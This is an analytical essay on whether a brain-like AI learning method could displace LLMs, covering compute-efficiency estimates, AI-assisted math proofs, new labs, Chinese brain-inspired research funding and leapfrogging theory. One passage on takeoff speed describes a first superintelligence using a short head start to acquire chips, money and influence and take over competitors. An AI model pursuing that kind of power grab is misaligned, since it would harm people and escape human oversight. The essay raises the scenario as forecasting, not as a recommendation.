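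Byrnes's example is nanochat, by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at 1/600 of the training cost. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 Google chips, while nanochat trains in three hours on eight H100s. The cost of reaching GPT-2's performance halved about every nine months, but much of the saving did not come from better algorithms.

| Source of the 600-fold saving | Byrnes's guess | Would a brain-like method have to wait for it? |
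| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | No, its developers could buy current chips |
| Better training data | 8-fold | Byrnes thinks not, since it would not rely on imitating text |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | Possibly |
| Software tuned to the chips | 2.5-fold | For a while, but tuning soon reaches a limit |

GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational pages. Only the 5-fold gain from better learning algorithms, about 26% a year over seven years, bears directly on the debate.

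Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms and engineering made AI about four times as efficient each year. At that rate, efficiency would rise 16,000-fold in seven years. Amodei may have meant his figure to describe only the current rate, but Byrnes also suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that goes to useful work falls from 60% to 40% until its engineers bring it back up. Someone could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency, but the company has only regained the performance it expected from the new chips.

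Several readers thought Byrnes had left out too much. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the study by Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, a training method that alone gives about a twofold gain. Byrnes then raised his estimate of the gains since the transformer from 3–5x to 10x. Others noted that small experiments can miss improvements that only help at large scale.

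A low rate of improvement could mean that there was little left to find, as Byrnes believes, or that the remaining improvements were hard to find. These explanations imply very different futures for a brain-like method. If the second is right, a method whose first version used 1,000 times as much compute as necessary might improve by only 26% a year, and so take 30 years to become efficient.

Nanochat also only matches GPT-2, a model that could barely hold a conversation. To get from GPT-2 to the models of 2026, developers added reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and tool use. Byrnes leaves these out because they are hard to express as savings in compute, but they account for much of what LLMs can now do. He would answer that a brain-like system could learn such skills for itself, just as a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot in a few hours without any redesign of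 the brain. This is a prediction of his theory about brain-like systems, so the history of LLMs can neither confirm nor refute it. Nanochat therefore gives some support to Byrnes's view of how soon a method becomes efficient at a fixed task, but very little to his view of how soon it acquires new abilities.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

Byrnes had another answer to the claim that someone would have found the method by now. He compared the method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had found a proof, despite a $1 million prize. He saw no reason to assume that the proof must therefore be long and complicated, since many proofs look simple once found.

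In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a long-standing result about how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function obey the hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, 102 days after Anthropic's announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof found with Claude.

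This supports one of Byrnes's points, that a long record of failure is poor evidence that an answer does not exist or is far off. Mathematicians had failed for 167 years, and an AI model had failed that summer, yet a solution was about three months away.

The proof counts against Byrnes's view of who makes discoveries. In 2025 he expected LLMs to remain everyday research aids, like a search engine or a programming library, and did not think they would become good enough to work as autonomous researchers. In mathematics, they now are good enough, or very nearly. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has also solved or substantially advanced decades-old problems in geometry, cryptography and other fields, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). So LLMs can go beyond existing human knowledge, at least where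 someone can check the answers.

The proof is weaker evidence about how simple a hidden idea probably is. Alpöge's first version had 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A version with 76,000 lines followed five days later. Lean code spells out steps that a mathematician would skip, so neither number measures how complicated the idea is. But the first solution to a hard problem can evidently be clumsy and then shrink very quickly, which is slight evidence that an efficient brain-like system would soon follow a crude one.

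A new learning method is harder to check than a mathematical proof. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement and a computer can tell whether a proof of it is correct, whereas a theory of the cortex has no comparable test short of a full training run. AI agents could run thousands of small tests, but these can mislead, just as small runs understated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The agents will therefore probably be more useful for improving a method that already works a little than for finding one in the first place.

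### What incumbents bring to the search

That pattern favors incumbents. Their AI researchers might not make the first discovery, but they could catch up quickly once they knew where to look. According to Live Science, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Thirty person-years is about 60,000 working hours, which 10,000 agents would finish in six hours if they could do the work as well as people and divide it perfectly. In practice, the developer would spend most of its time waiting for training runs.

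Leading companies also have better AI models for research than the ones they sell. Anthropic and OpenAI made their mathematical discoveries partly with unreleased models. A startup that searches for a new paradigm with a rented model could therefore be competing with a company that uses a more capable one. The startup's advantage is that it can explore ideas the larger company ignores. Researchers at a large laboratory have a strong reason to improve the LLMs that bring in its revenue, and they may neglect an idea that does worse than LLMs for its first few years.

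Computing power for experiments is a smaller advantage than it looks, because small tests would rule out most designs. Byrnes thinks the researchers doing the real work are those who play with toy models and post their papers and code online. If he is right, a few good people could discover the new paradigm almost anywhere, and a large company's chips would matter mainly after that.

Incumbents have sometimes published a method without revealing everything outsiders would need to use it as well. One of Byrnes's readers compared Gopher, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2021, with two families of openly documented models from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on a test of common sense with roughly a tenth of the compute, and its published design did not explain why. Byrnes suspects the reason was its training data, which included four million books. Whatever the cause, outsiders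 had still not matched Gopher's efficiency two years later.

### The new laboratories

Investors have put several billion dollars into laboratories seeking alternatives to larger LLMs, or cheaper ways to build them. The largest round for a brain-inspired AI company went to Flourish, founded by Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier helped create Internet Explorer, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, reports that about a fifth of the money came from Bezos.

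| Laboratory | What it is working on | Money raised in 2026 | Backers linked to large AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flourish | The brain's "core algorithm", for AI that uses much less power | $500 million | Alphabet's investment arm GV, Jeff Bezos |
| Flapping Airplanes | Training with less data and compute | $1.18 billion | GV, Nvidia |
| AMI Labs | World models, which learn to predict how their surroundings behave | About $1 billion | |
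| Noeri | AI that improves itself | $110 million | Nvidia |

Flourish is the closest of these to Byrnes's proposal. It plans to study cortical columns, the repeated circuits of the cortex, with its own electron microscopes, and reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Its target is a system that runs on 20 to 50 watts, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026), but it has not yet shown one that works. It also plans to release a continuously learning model for consumer devices. That would be a useful early test, because no brain-inspired language model has yet demonstrated continuous learning.

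Flapping Airplanes is less interested in biology. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the San Francisco company has no product and has been rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Co-founder Asher Spector said that even 10% more performance from each chip would be very valuable. Such an improvement would strengthen the current paradigm. The company intends to sell its technology to other AI companies, so the incumbents could buy it.

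AMI Labs belongs to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who has long argued that LLMs are not enough. Noeri comes from the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). Almost any kind of AI could be designed to improve itself, so Noeri's choice of that goal is little evidence of whether the company will depart from LLMs.

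These four laboratories raised about $2.8 billion, less than half a percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. This difference may not matter for a brain-like method. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $670,000, at a price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Flourish's funding would pay for about 750 such attempts. If Greenblatt is right and the first version needs 1,000 times more compute, one attempt would cost more than Flourish has raised. The company would then have to sell itself or share its idea with someone who owns a large data centre.

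Alphabet has invested in Flourish and Flapping Airplanes through GV, and Nvidia has invested in Flapping Airplanes and Noeri. A minority stake gives an investor a share of the profits and often an early sense that the company's work is going well, which may be enough to prompt the investor to make a takeover bid or start its own research programme. It does not entitle the investor to the company's research secrets.

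### How long a simple idea would stay secret

Researchers can easily take a simple idea to another company. If 30 pages can explain the core of an LLM, an experienced researcher could remember the core of a brain-like method without copying any files. Researchers also change employers often. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a page of news summaries, relays a Financial Times report that Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with other senior people from Google. The company, which aims to speed up science with AI, has raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 staff. Anyone who makes such a move will remember well which experiments worked and which were a waste of time.

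Rivals may not need the details of a new approach to catch up. In September, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described rumours about the origins of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, news of a promising approach was enough for a rival with thousands of agents to finish first. If OpenAI is right, two groups reached similar ideas independently at about the same time. In either case, a discoverer may not have an idea to itself for long.

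A small group working on a brain-like method could plausibly keep its work secret for a year. It would have few employees to lose, no product for rivals to examine and, on Byrnes's estimates, no need to impress investors or rent enough chips to attract attention. Secrecy would become harder if the method worked, because the group would want to hire people and its results would be worth stealing.

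The value of a secret depends on the speed of the takeoff. The table shows how far a follower has progressed on the day the leader reaches superintelligence, assuming the follower learns the idea some time after the leader starts and then progresses at the same steady pace.

| Leader's time from obscurity to superintelligence | Follower learns after 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
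| 2 years | 96% of the way | 88% | 50% |
| 6 months | 83% | 50% | Not started |
| 2 weeks | Not started | Not started | Not started |

Keeping a new paradigm secret for three months gives the leader only a modest advantage if takeoff lasts two years, but a complete one if it lasts two weeks. Byrnes worries that in a fast takeoff the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to crush or take over all its competitors. It could use a short head start to acquire chips, money and influence before a second system existed. A follower with more researchers and AI agents would progress faster than the table assumes, but in a two-week takeoff it would have almost no time to use them.

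The discoverers might also reveal the idea before anyone knows how important it is. Academic researchers usually publish, and a paper on a toy model of the cortex would look much like the dozens before it. The lead would then go to whoever first recognised the paper's importance and tested the idea at scale. A company whose AI agents could read and try out every new paper would have a good chance of being first, even if none of its own researchers had ever studied the brain.

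## China's brain-inspired research and the balance between countries

American AI companies have a commercial reason to neglect alternatives to LLMs, but a government can pay researchers to pursue them anyway. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that China funds this research and the United States mostly does not. They wrote *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). William Hannas, the lead author, was previously the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China.

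The CSET researchers describe American AI research as a "monoculture" that depends on LLMs. They warn that if LLMs fail to reach AGI, American and European developers will have few alternatives, while China will already have other projects under way. They compare this with the solar panel industry, which the Chinese government decided around 2000 to lead. China now makes at least 75% of the world's panels.

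Solar panels already worked when China started investing in them, and the challenge was to make them cheaply. The comparison is reasonable for neuromorphic chips, which exist and need a manufacturer, but poor for a brain-like learning method, because nobody has found one.

### Four scientists, four proposals

Hannas and colleagues collect the views of ten senior Chinese scientists who doubt that LLMs alone will lead to AGI. Four of the most prominent want to build quite different things.

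Zhu Songchun, a harsh critic of LLMs, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). He compares the achievements of China's LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. He wants an agent that acts in a real or simulated environment, sets its own tasks and follows built-in values. His slogan is "small data, big tasks", whereas LLMs use huge amounts of data to learn the small task of predicting text.

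BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) presents Tong Tong, a virtual little girl released in 2024, as the world's first general AI agent. Zhu co-wrote the Tong Test, which defines what a general agent must be able to do, so BIGAI is partly judging its own work.

Zhu's approach is a form of embodied AI, which Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) describe as systems that make their own decisions, act in the physical world and learn from the results. Embodied AI is an alternative to training on text alone, but it does not have to copy anything from the brain and can run on an ordinary neural network.

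Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, believes that AI has to mirror the brain's structure and the way evolution shaped it. He is building a general AI platform from spiking networks, in which the timing of pulses carries information. His group has published spiking networks with evolving circuits, and others that help agents cooperate by modelling one another's internal states.

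Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, sees three routes to AGI: models trained on huge amounts of data, embodied models trained by reinforcement learning, and brain emulation. He expects scaling to keep working, but thinks AGI will require combining all three. In 2019, he and two colleagues predicted that within 20 years machines would be structured much like the brain and perform far better.

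Xu Bo, who directs the Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming have suggested improving or replacing backpropagation, the standard calculation that works backwards from a network's error to adjust each parameter. One candidate is a rule based on the timing of spikes, which strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the sending neuron fires just after. Each connection can then learn from the signals at its two ends, without waiting for an error calculated across the whole network. Xu and Pu also suggest copying the chemical signals that change how readily a connection learns, and the rules that turn short-term memories into long-term ones.

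| Scientist | Main proposal | View of LLMs | Closest kind of brain-inspired AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu Songchun | Agents with built-in values that learn by acting | A dead end | None |
| Zeng Yi | Spiking networks that mirror the brain's structure | Not enough | Brain-styled models |
| Huang Tiejun | A combination of three routes | One of the three | Whole brain emulation |
| Xu Bo | Learning rules from neuroscience | Could grow towards AGI by interacting with the world | Brain-like learning algorithm |

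Only Xu's proposal closely resembles Byrnes's brain-like AGI, which could sharply reduce the compute needed for training. Zeng's spiking networks might mainly save energy, and Zhu's agents could need a great deal of compute to simulate their surroundings. China is therefore dividing its effort among several approaches that are each unlikely to succeed, which improves its chance of finding one that works but leaves less money and fewer people for each.

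### What the search for papers found

To check whether Chinese research matched these public statements, Hannas and colleagues looked for papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that dealt with both general AI and LLMs. A database search found 35 papers, and a web search found 43 more. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of work on the problems that keep LLMs from becoming general.

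We can't tell from these numbers how much of China's research goes into alternatives. The expert picked examples rather than a random sample, and the search would have missed papers on spiking chips that never mention LLMs. The study also included no similar search of American papers. American researchers write about hallucinations and weak reasoning too, so such a search might have made them look just as doubtful about LLMs.

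Many of the highlighted papers are about improving LLMs rather than replacing them. Judging by the titles, only three of the 24 concern brain-inspired methods, all involving spiking networks. At least five describe ways to improve or extend existing models, for instance through cheaper fine-tuning or better prompts. Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie co-wrote one of these five. Yang later founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, and Tang founded Zhipu, another leading LLM company. Tang is also among the ten doubters. He thinks models will need a body and some ideas from biology, but also that scaling "still has a long way to go".

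Scientists like Tang can doubt that LLMs are enough and still spend most of their effort on them, and the companies behind China's strongest models all build LLMs. Official plans also focus mostly on LLMs. In May 2023, Beijing's city government published a plan for AGI in which four of the five items in the technology section concerned LLMs. The fifth called for exploring new paths, including embodied and brain-inspired AI.

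Some of the criticism is also out of date. Zhu said that LLMs lacked mathematical reasoning, and Hannas and colleagues wrote that they had no explicit mechanism for reasoning. Claude has since helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. The complaints about energy use and the difficulty of teaching a model new things after its release have held up better.

### A real research community

China's interest in brain-inspired AI is serious and began well before ChatGPT. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) identified 30 Chinese institutes whose work combines brain science and AI. On average, these opened in 2013, four years earlier than the country's new AI colleges and institutes. The report also counted 561 Chinese-language papers on brain-inspired AI from 2010 to 2019, with the annual count rising from 8 to 112.

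Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist who assessed the research for CSET, found a core of committed scientists, mostly in Beijing and Shanghai, but also found that some provincial institutes had taken the extra money available in 2016 and continued their earlier work. Many of the 30 institutes also study brain mapping or brain–computer interfaces. This research is valuable for medicine and might eventually inspire better AI, but it is not an attempt to build AI.

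CSET also sent a survey to nearly 850 Chinese researchers and received 49 complete replies. About three-quarters expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI someday, and most of those thought it would take over ten years. Nearly all (92%) named weak basic research as an obstacle, and only 16% named a lack of funding. So few replies are only a rough guide. But six years later, in the interview presented by 冀, Zhang Xu similarly said that the biggest obstacle to bringing brain-inspired AI to market was a shortage of trained people.

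### The experiment in Wuhan

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes Wuhan as the site of the most ambitious Chinese alternative to standard LLM development. Two groups are using the city as a test bed. In 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced an AI platform for the city's industries. It relies on Zidong Taichu, a large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters. A Peking University institute, with Zhu as chief scientist, followed in 2022 and built a "social simulator".

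The simulator is a three-dimensional virtual world whose developers say it can hold millions of simulated people. Officials would use it to predict the effects of policies and monitor crowd movements. The developers hope an AI will learn from this simulated society, and from data about the real city, in a way that a fixed collection of text could never allow. They also want the AI's values to match those of the Chinese Communist Party.

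Hannas and colleagues think the project may spread across China and could be more important than DeepSeek's models. Their evidence is mostly announcements by the developers and officials, and it includes no test results that would allow a comparison with LLMs. The project depends partly on LLM-style technology. Zidong Taichu is a large generative model, and LLMs control the virtual people in a related simulator that Tsinghua University researchers published in 2025. So far, the Wuhan project looks more like an attempt to give large models richer experience than a break with the current approach to AI.

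Wuhan's main AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, equivalent to at most 1,000 H100s. That is far less than Colossus 2 has, but by Carlsmith's estimate, it could still do the computation of a human lifetime of learning in about a month. If a Chinese institute thought of the right method for brain-like AI, a chip shortage would probably not stop it from running the first test.

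### Three billion yuan

Spending is better evidence of priorities than speeches. Total investment and financing in China's brain-inspired AI came to over 3 billion yuan (about $420 million), according to a 2026 Chinese industry report cited by 冀. That is less than the American startup Flourish raised in one round, and under 1% of what Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend that much about every five hours in 2026.

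The Chinese total appears to cover investment in companies, so it probably leaves out most research grants, though it does include some state-backed money. In September, the investment arm of CRRC, the state-owned train maker, led a funding round that raised several hundred million yuan for a Hefei company (投中网, *中科类脑完成数亿元B+轮战略融资*, 2026). The label "brain-inspired" is also applied loosely. Zhang counts Cambricon among the early successes of combining brain science with AI, yet Cambricon's chips mostly run ordinary neural networks.

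Public research money is harder to add up. China's national project on brain science and brain-inspired research offered 3.148 billion yuan, about $490 million at the time, in its call for proposals, *脑科学与类脑研究重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021). The money covered 59 topics in five areas, and most projects were to last five years. Brain-inspired computing shared one area with brain–computer interfaces, while the others included brain diseases and child development. If the five areas received equal shares, the one that included brain-inspired computing got about $20 million a year.

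### American and European programmes

The United States and Europe have also paid for brain-inspired research, and in some cases began earlier. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a neuromorphic chip programme called SyNAPSE in 2008. The programme funded the IBM work that led to NorthPole. IARPA, DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies, paid for the MICrONS map of mouse cortex, hoping to find better machine learning methods. The European Union's Human Brain Project built two large neuromorphic computers in Manchester and Heidelberg.

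| Programme | Approximate budget | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China: Academy of Sciences brain atlas, from 2012 | $84 million over ten years | Brain mapping, later also brain-inspired AI |
| China: national brain project, 2021 call | $490 million, mostly over five years | Brain science, medicine and brain-inspired computing |
| China: Chinese Institute for Brain Research, Beijing | $56 million a year at full capacity | Neuroscience and brain-inspired computing |
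| China: G60 science park, Shanghai, from 2018 | $1.5 billion, then $2.85 billion for a second phase | Turning brain research into products, with cloned monkeys for experiments |
| US: BRAIN Initiative, National Institutes of Health | Over $3 billion from 2014 to 2023 | Tools for studying the brain |
| US: MICrONS, from 2016 | $100 million | Brain mapping for machine learning |
| US: SyNAPSE, 2008 to 2014 | $53 million for IBM's part | Neuromorphic chips |
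| Europe: Human Brain Project, 2013 to 2023 | €600 million | Brain simulation, medicine and neuromorphic computing |

Most of these programmes combine AI with medicine and basic science, so we can't tell from their totals which government spends most on brain-inspired AI. The uncertainty is largest for Shanghai's science park. If a tenth of its budget went to AI, that would be about $435 million, as much as all the reported financing for Chinese companies. Hannas and colleagues caution that nobody can calculate from public data what China's main science foundation spends on the field, and that local governments also contribute.

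The table is still evidence against a simple contrast between a China that pursues many approaches to AI and a United States that pursues only one. During the 2010s, American and European governments supported all the main kinds of brain-inspired research. The contrast is stronger now because the Human Brain Project has ended and annual funding for the BRAIN Initiative fell by about half between 2023 and 2025, while China's national project continues. But private American money has partly replaced this public funding, and Flourish's investors are paying for the kind of research that CSET said the market neglected.

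### The plan for 2026 to 2030

China's legislature approved a new five-year plan in March 2026. It promises "extraordinary measures" to make the country a leader in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), the briefing firm Trivium China calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

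The plan itself, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, mentions AGI only briefly. It encourages exploring paths to AGI, as well as work on AI agents, embodied AI, models that handle several kinds of data, and groups of cooperating systems. It also calls for more efficient ways to train and run models. AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026) notes a commitment to research on new model architectures and their core algorithms. Several of these headings could cover brain-inspired projects, but they could also cover work on more efficient transformers.

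The main text of the chapters on industry, science and AI does not name brain-inspired AI, though it lists embodied AI and brain–computer interfaces among future industries. China's 2017 national AI plan used the Chinese term for "brain-inspired" 20 times, by Hannas and colleagues' count. This change of vocabulary does not prove that the government has lost interest, but recent decisions also favour brain–computer interfaces. The Chinese Academy of Sciences made them a priority for 2026 to 2030, alongside AI in general, according to Inside BCI's *Chinese Academy of Sciences names brain-computer interfaces a priority field* (2026).

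In October, researchers in Beijing started three projects under the national brain programme. All three are on brain–computer interfaces, mainly for restoring or decoding movement, according to 第一财经's *“脑科学与类脑研究”国家科技重大专项项目正式启动* (2026). The projects could help paralysed people long before they had any effect on the AI race.

Local governments remain interested in brain-inspired AI as an industry. Shanghai's Yangpu district has issued measures to promote it. Zhang predicts that personal computers based on brain-inspired AI will reach ordinary homes within five years. He wants households, hospitals and small firms to train their own specialised models cheaply, without sending private data elsewhere. He presents this as an addition to existing AI, and hopes China will lead in "certain areas" of the next generation.

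### Does scarcity drive innovation?

Chinese developers have a reason to want a method that needs fewer chips. Speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, Lin Junyang said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Chan attributes the Chinese industry's focus on efficiency partly to limited computing power and capital. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* says that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to cut costs and produce chips domestically.

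So far, the pressure has mainly produced LLMs that are cheaper to train and run, such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's transformers. Even SpikingBrain started as one of Alibaba's LLMs. Improving existing LLMs is a sensible choice for a company with customers, because halving the cost of running a model saves money immediately, whereas a new learning method might never work.

Scarce compute can also discourage risky research. Lin said that OpenAI and others were putting "massive computational resources" into next-generation research. If an American laboratory had 10 to 100 times as much compute as a Chinese rival, a tenth of it would equal one to ten times the rival's entire supply. The American laboratory could use that tenth to try many unusual ideas without delaying its next LLM, while the Chinese laboratory would have to choose between trying new methods and building its next LLM on schedule.

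This disadvantage matters much less for a brain-like method that researchers can test in small experiments. State institutes are better placed than companies to look for one because they do not have to serve millions of users or match each new release from Anthropic or OpenAI. A Chinese breakthrough in brain-like learning is therefore more likely to come from a laboratory like Xu's than from DeepSeek.

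The curbs on distillation that began in November could give Chinese companies more reason to pursue alternatives, since they may lose one of the cheapest ways to improve an LLM. But most would probably first try to collect better data, buy more Huawei chips and make their transformers still more efficient.

Hannas and colleagues suggest a political motive that does not depend on chips. Nobody can fully inspect or control what an LLM will write, which is a problem for a government that censors information. Zhu offers officials an AI with the state's preferred values built in. The state could therefore keep funding his programme even if its agents remain much less capable than LLMs, so continued support would be weak evidence that the approach was working.

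### If a Chinese laboratory found the method first

A discovery in China might not give China a long lead. Nearly all the scientists in CSET's 2020 survey regularly worked with foreign colleagues, and 86% had studied or worked abroad. Academic researchers also want to publish. If the Institute of Automation published a brain-like learning method, as it did with SpikingBrain, American companies could test it within days on far more chips than any Chinese laboratory has.

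The Chinese government could order researchers to keep a promising method secret, but officials would first have to recognise its importance while choosing among dozens of theories of the brain, most of them wrong. Secrecy would also cut the researchers off from foreign colleagues, whom 88% of the survey's respondents considered important to their work.

A neuromorphic chip could change the balance between countries for longer than a new learning method could. American engineers could copy a published design, but they would need factories to make it, and American companies have built their software and data centres around other chips. If the chips worked well even when made with older equipment, China could produce them in large numbers, and it has the electricity to run them. China may therefore gain more from neuromorphic chips, even though a new learning method would do more to change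 what AI can do.

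## What new technologies did to earlier races between countries and firms

Solar panels are one example of what economists call leapfrogging, in which a follower overtakes an incumbent by adopting a new technology first or better. China has recently done it in electric cars. But incumbents have also adopted new technologies first and kept their lead, and some promising technologies never caught on.

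### Why experience can hold a leader back

Countries that lead an industry sometimes fall behind, even though they get more practice than their rivals and so should pull further ahead every year. In 1700, income per head in the Netherlands was about 50% higher than in Britain, but by 1820 Britain was 14% ahead. The United States later overtook Britain. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains such reversals with a model of two countries whose factories become more productive with experience, though more slowly as a technology matures.

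Then a new technology appears. It is better than the old one for producers with equal experience of both, but the leader has long experience of the old technology and none of the new. The leader's firms would become less productive if they switched, so they don't. The follower's firms have little experience to give up and pay lower wages, so they adopt the new technology if

starting productivity with the new technology ÷ leader's productivity with the old > follower's wage ÷ leader's wage

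Suppose a worker in the leading country makes 100 units a day with the old technology and would make 80 with the new one, while wages in the follower country are two-thirds as high. The leader's firms keep the old technology because it produces more. The follower's firms can adopt the new one and still undercut them, because their workers make 80% as much for two-thirds of the wage. Those workers then improve quickly and in time make more than 100 units a day, while the leader has little left to learn about its mature technology.

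In the eighteenth century, the Dutch were doing well from shipping, banking and trade, and took little interest in cotton spinning. The poorer English took it up and found that it had far more potential.

In the model, even far-sighted firms in the leading country may not switch to the new technology early. Know-how spreads freely within a country, so a firm that switched early would pay the whole cost while other firms in the country shared the benefit. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could correct this by paying firms to switch.

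In the economic model, leapfrogging happens only if the wage gap between countries is large, the new technology looks unproductive to experienced producers, experience with the old technology helps little with the new one, and the new one eventually becomes much better. Today's spiking language models do look unproductive, since they need over ten times the training compute of a transformer. The wage condition fits AI poorly. Chinese researchers may cost less than American ones, but chips are a larger expense and are harder for Chinese developers to get. Google and OpenAI can also keep much of what they learn to themselves, which gives them more reason than the firms in the model to persist with a method that does badly at first.

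Other research looks at firms rather than countries. A monopolist gains less than a newcomer from a better product, because part of the new revenue only replaces its existing sales. According to Brezis and colleagues, economists have shown that a monopolist would still innovate first if it knew the outcome in advance, but may try less hard than its challengers when the outcome is uncertain. The search for a brain-like learning method has one of the most uncertain outcomes in AI.

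The theory has a mixed record of predicting the future. In 1993, Brezis and colleagues thought that Japan might be overtaking the United States. But Japan's growth had already begun to stall, and its income per head is still well below America's.

### Which skills survive

In a 1986 study of the history of cement, airlines and minicomputers, the organisation researchers Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson divided major technical changes into those that build on existing firms' skills and those that make those skills obsolete. Existing firms usually introduced the changes that built on their skills, which made these firms stronger, while newcomers usually introduced the others.

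*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) adds a case that is harder for incumbents to recognise, in which a product keeps nearly all its old parts but connects them in a new way. The incumbent still understands every part, so it thinks it understands the product. But its departments, habits and sense of which problems matter suit the old arrangement.

They tested this idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. They interviewed more than 100 people and collected sales and research costs for every product developed between 1962 and 1986. The basic optical technology stayed the same, but the arrangement of the machines' parts changed four times, and a different company led the market each time.

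| Generation of machine | Leading company's share of sales | Previous leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, no significant sales |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The old leaders usually invested heavily in the next generation and still failed. Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. These machines press a patterned mask against the silicon, which can damage both. Kasper was the first to sell a contact aligner that could also work with a small gap between the mask and the silicon, but it treated this as a minor extra. Working with a gap required an accurate mechanism to set it, and Kasper's mechanism had never needed to be very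 accurate before. When customers complained of errors, Kasper blamed the way they processed the silicon, which had been the usual cause with its older machines. Its engineers then examined Canon's much better machine and decided it was a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

An AI company could make the same mistake. If its researchers tested a continually learning system with LLM benchmarks, they would measure it on its first day and might never see what it could do after a month of practice. A brain-like method built from familiar neural network parts could be easier to underestimate than a neuromorphic chip, which is obviously different.

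Incumbents can survive the loss of their technical skills if they own other things the new product needs, such as factories, customers or a sales force. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a comparison of two major changes in cancer drug research, argues that access to the new skills matters as much as the loss of the old ones. Google, for instance, could hire neuroscientists or buy a company like Flourish, and it would still have its own chips and billions of users.

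### Ding on spreading a technology

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a few general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power between countries, and that the advantage goes to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. This spread usually takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers and on close links between universities and industry. Ding thinks most accounts of national rivalry pay too much attention to who invents a technology or dominates the industry that makes it.

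In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals. The United States became the leading economy anyway, which Ding attributes largely to the spread of machine tools and mechanical engineering across American industry. In the 1980s, Japan overtook the United States in memory chips, and its companies had about half of the world semiconductor market by 1988. But American businesses used computers more widely, and Japan did not become the leading economic power.

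If Ding is right, the country that discovers a brain-like method may gain less from it than the country with the most people able to apply it. Cheap, low-power chips could matter a great deal because they would let more factories, hospitals and small firms use AI. His view makes China's emphasis on adoption look sensible, although he has argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

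Ding's theory assumes that people adapt a technology to each industry, and that rivals have decades to respond. A brain-like AGI could do much of this adaptation itself. If Byrnes is right about a two-year takeoff, the race could be over before ordinary diffusion has really begun. Ding's theory is therefore more useful for a gradual change, such as better chips, than for the sudden change Byrnes expects.

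### HMS Dreadnought

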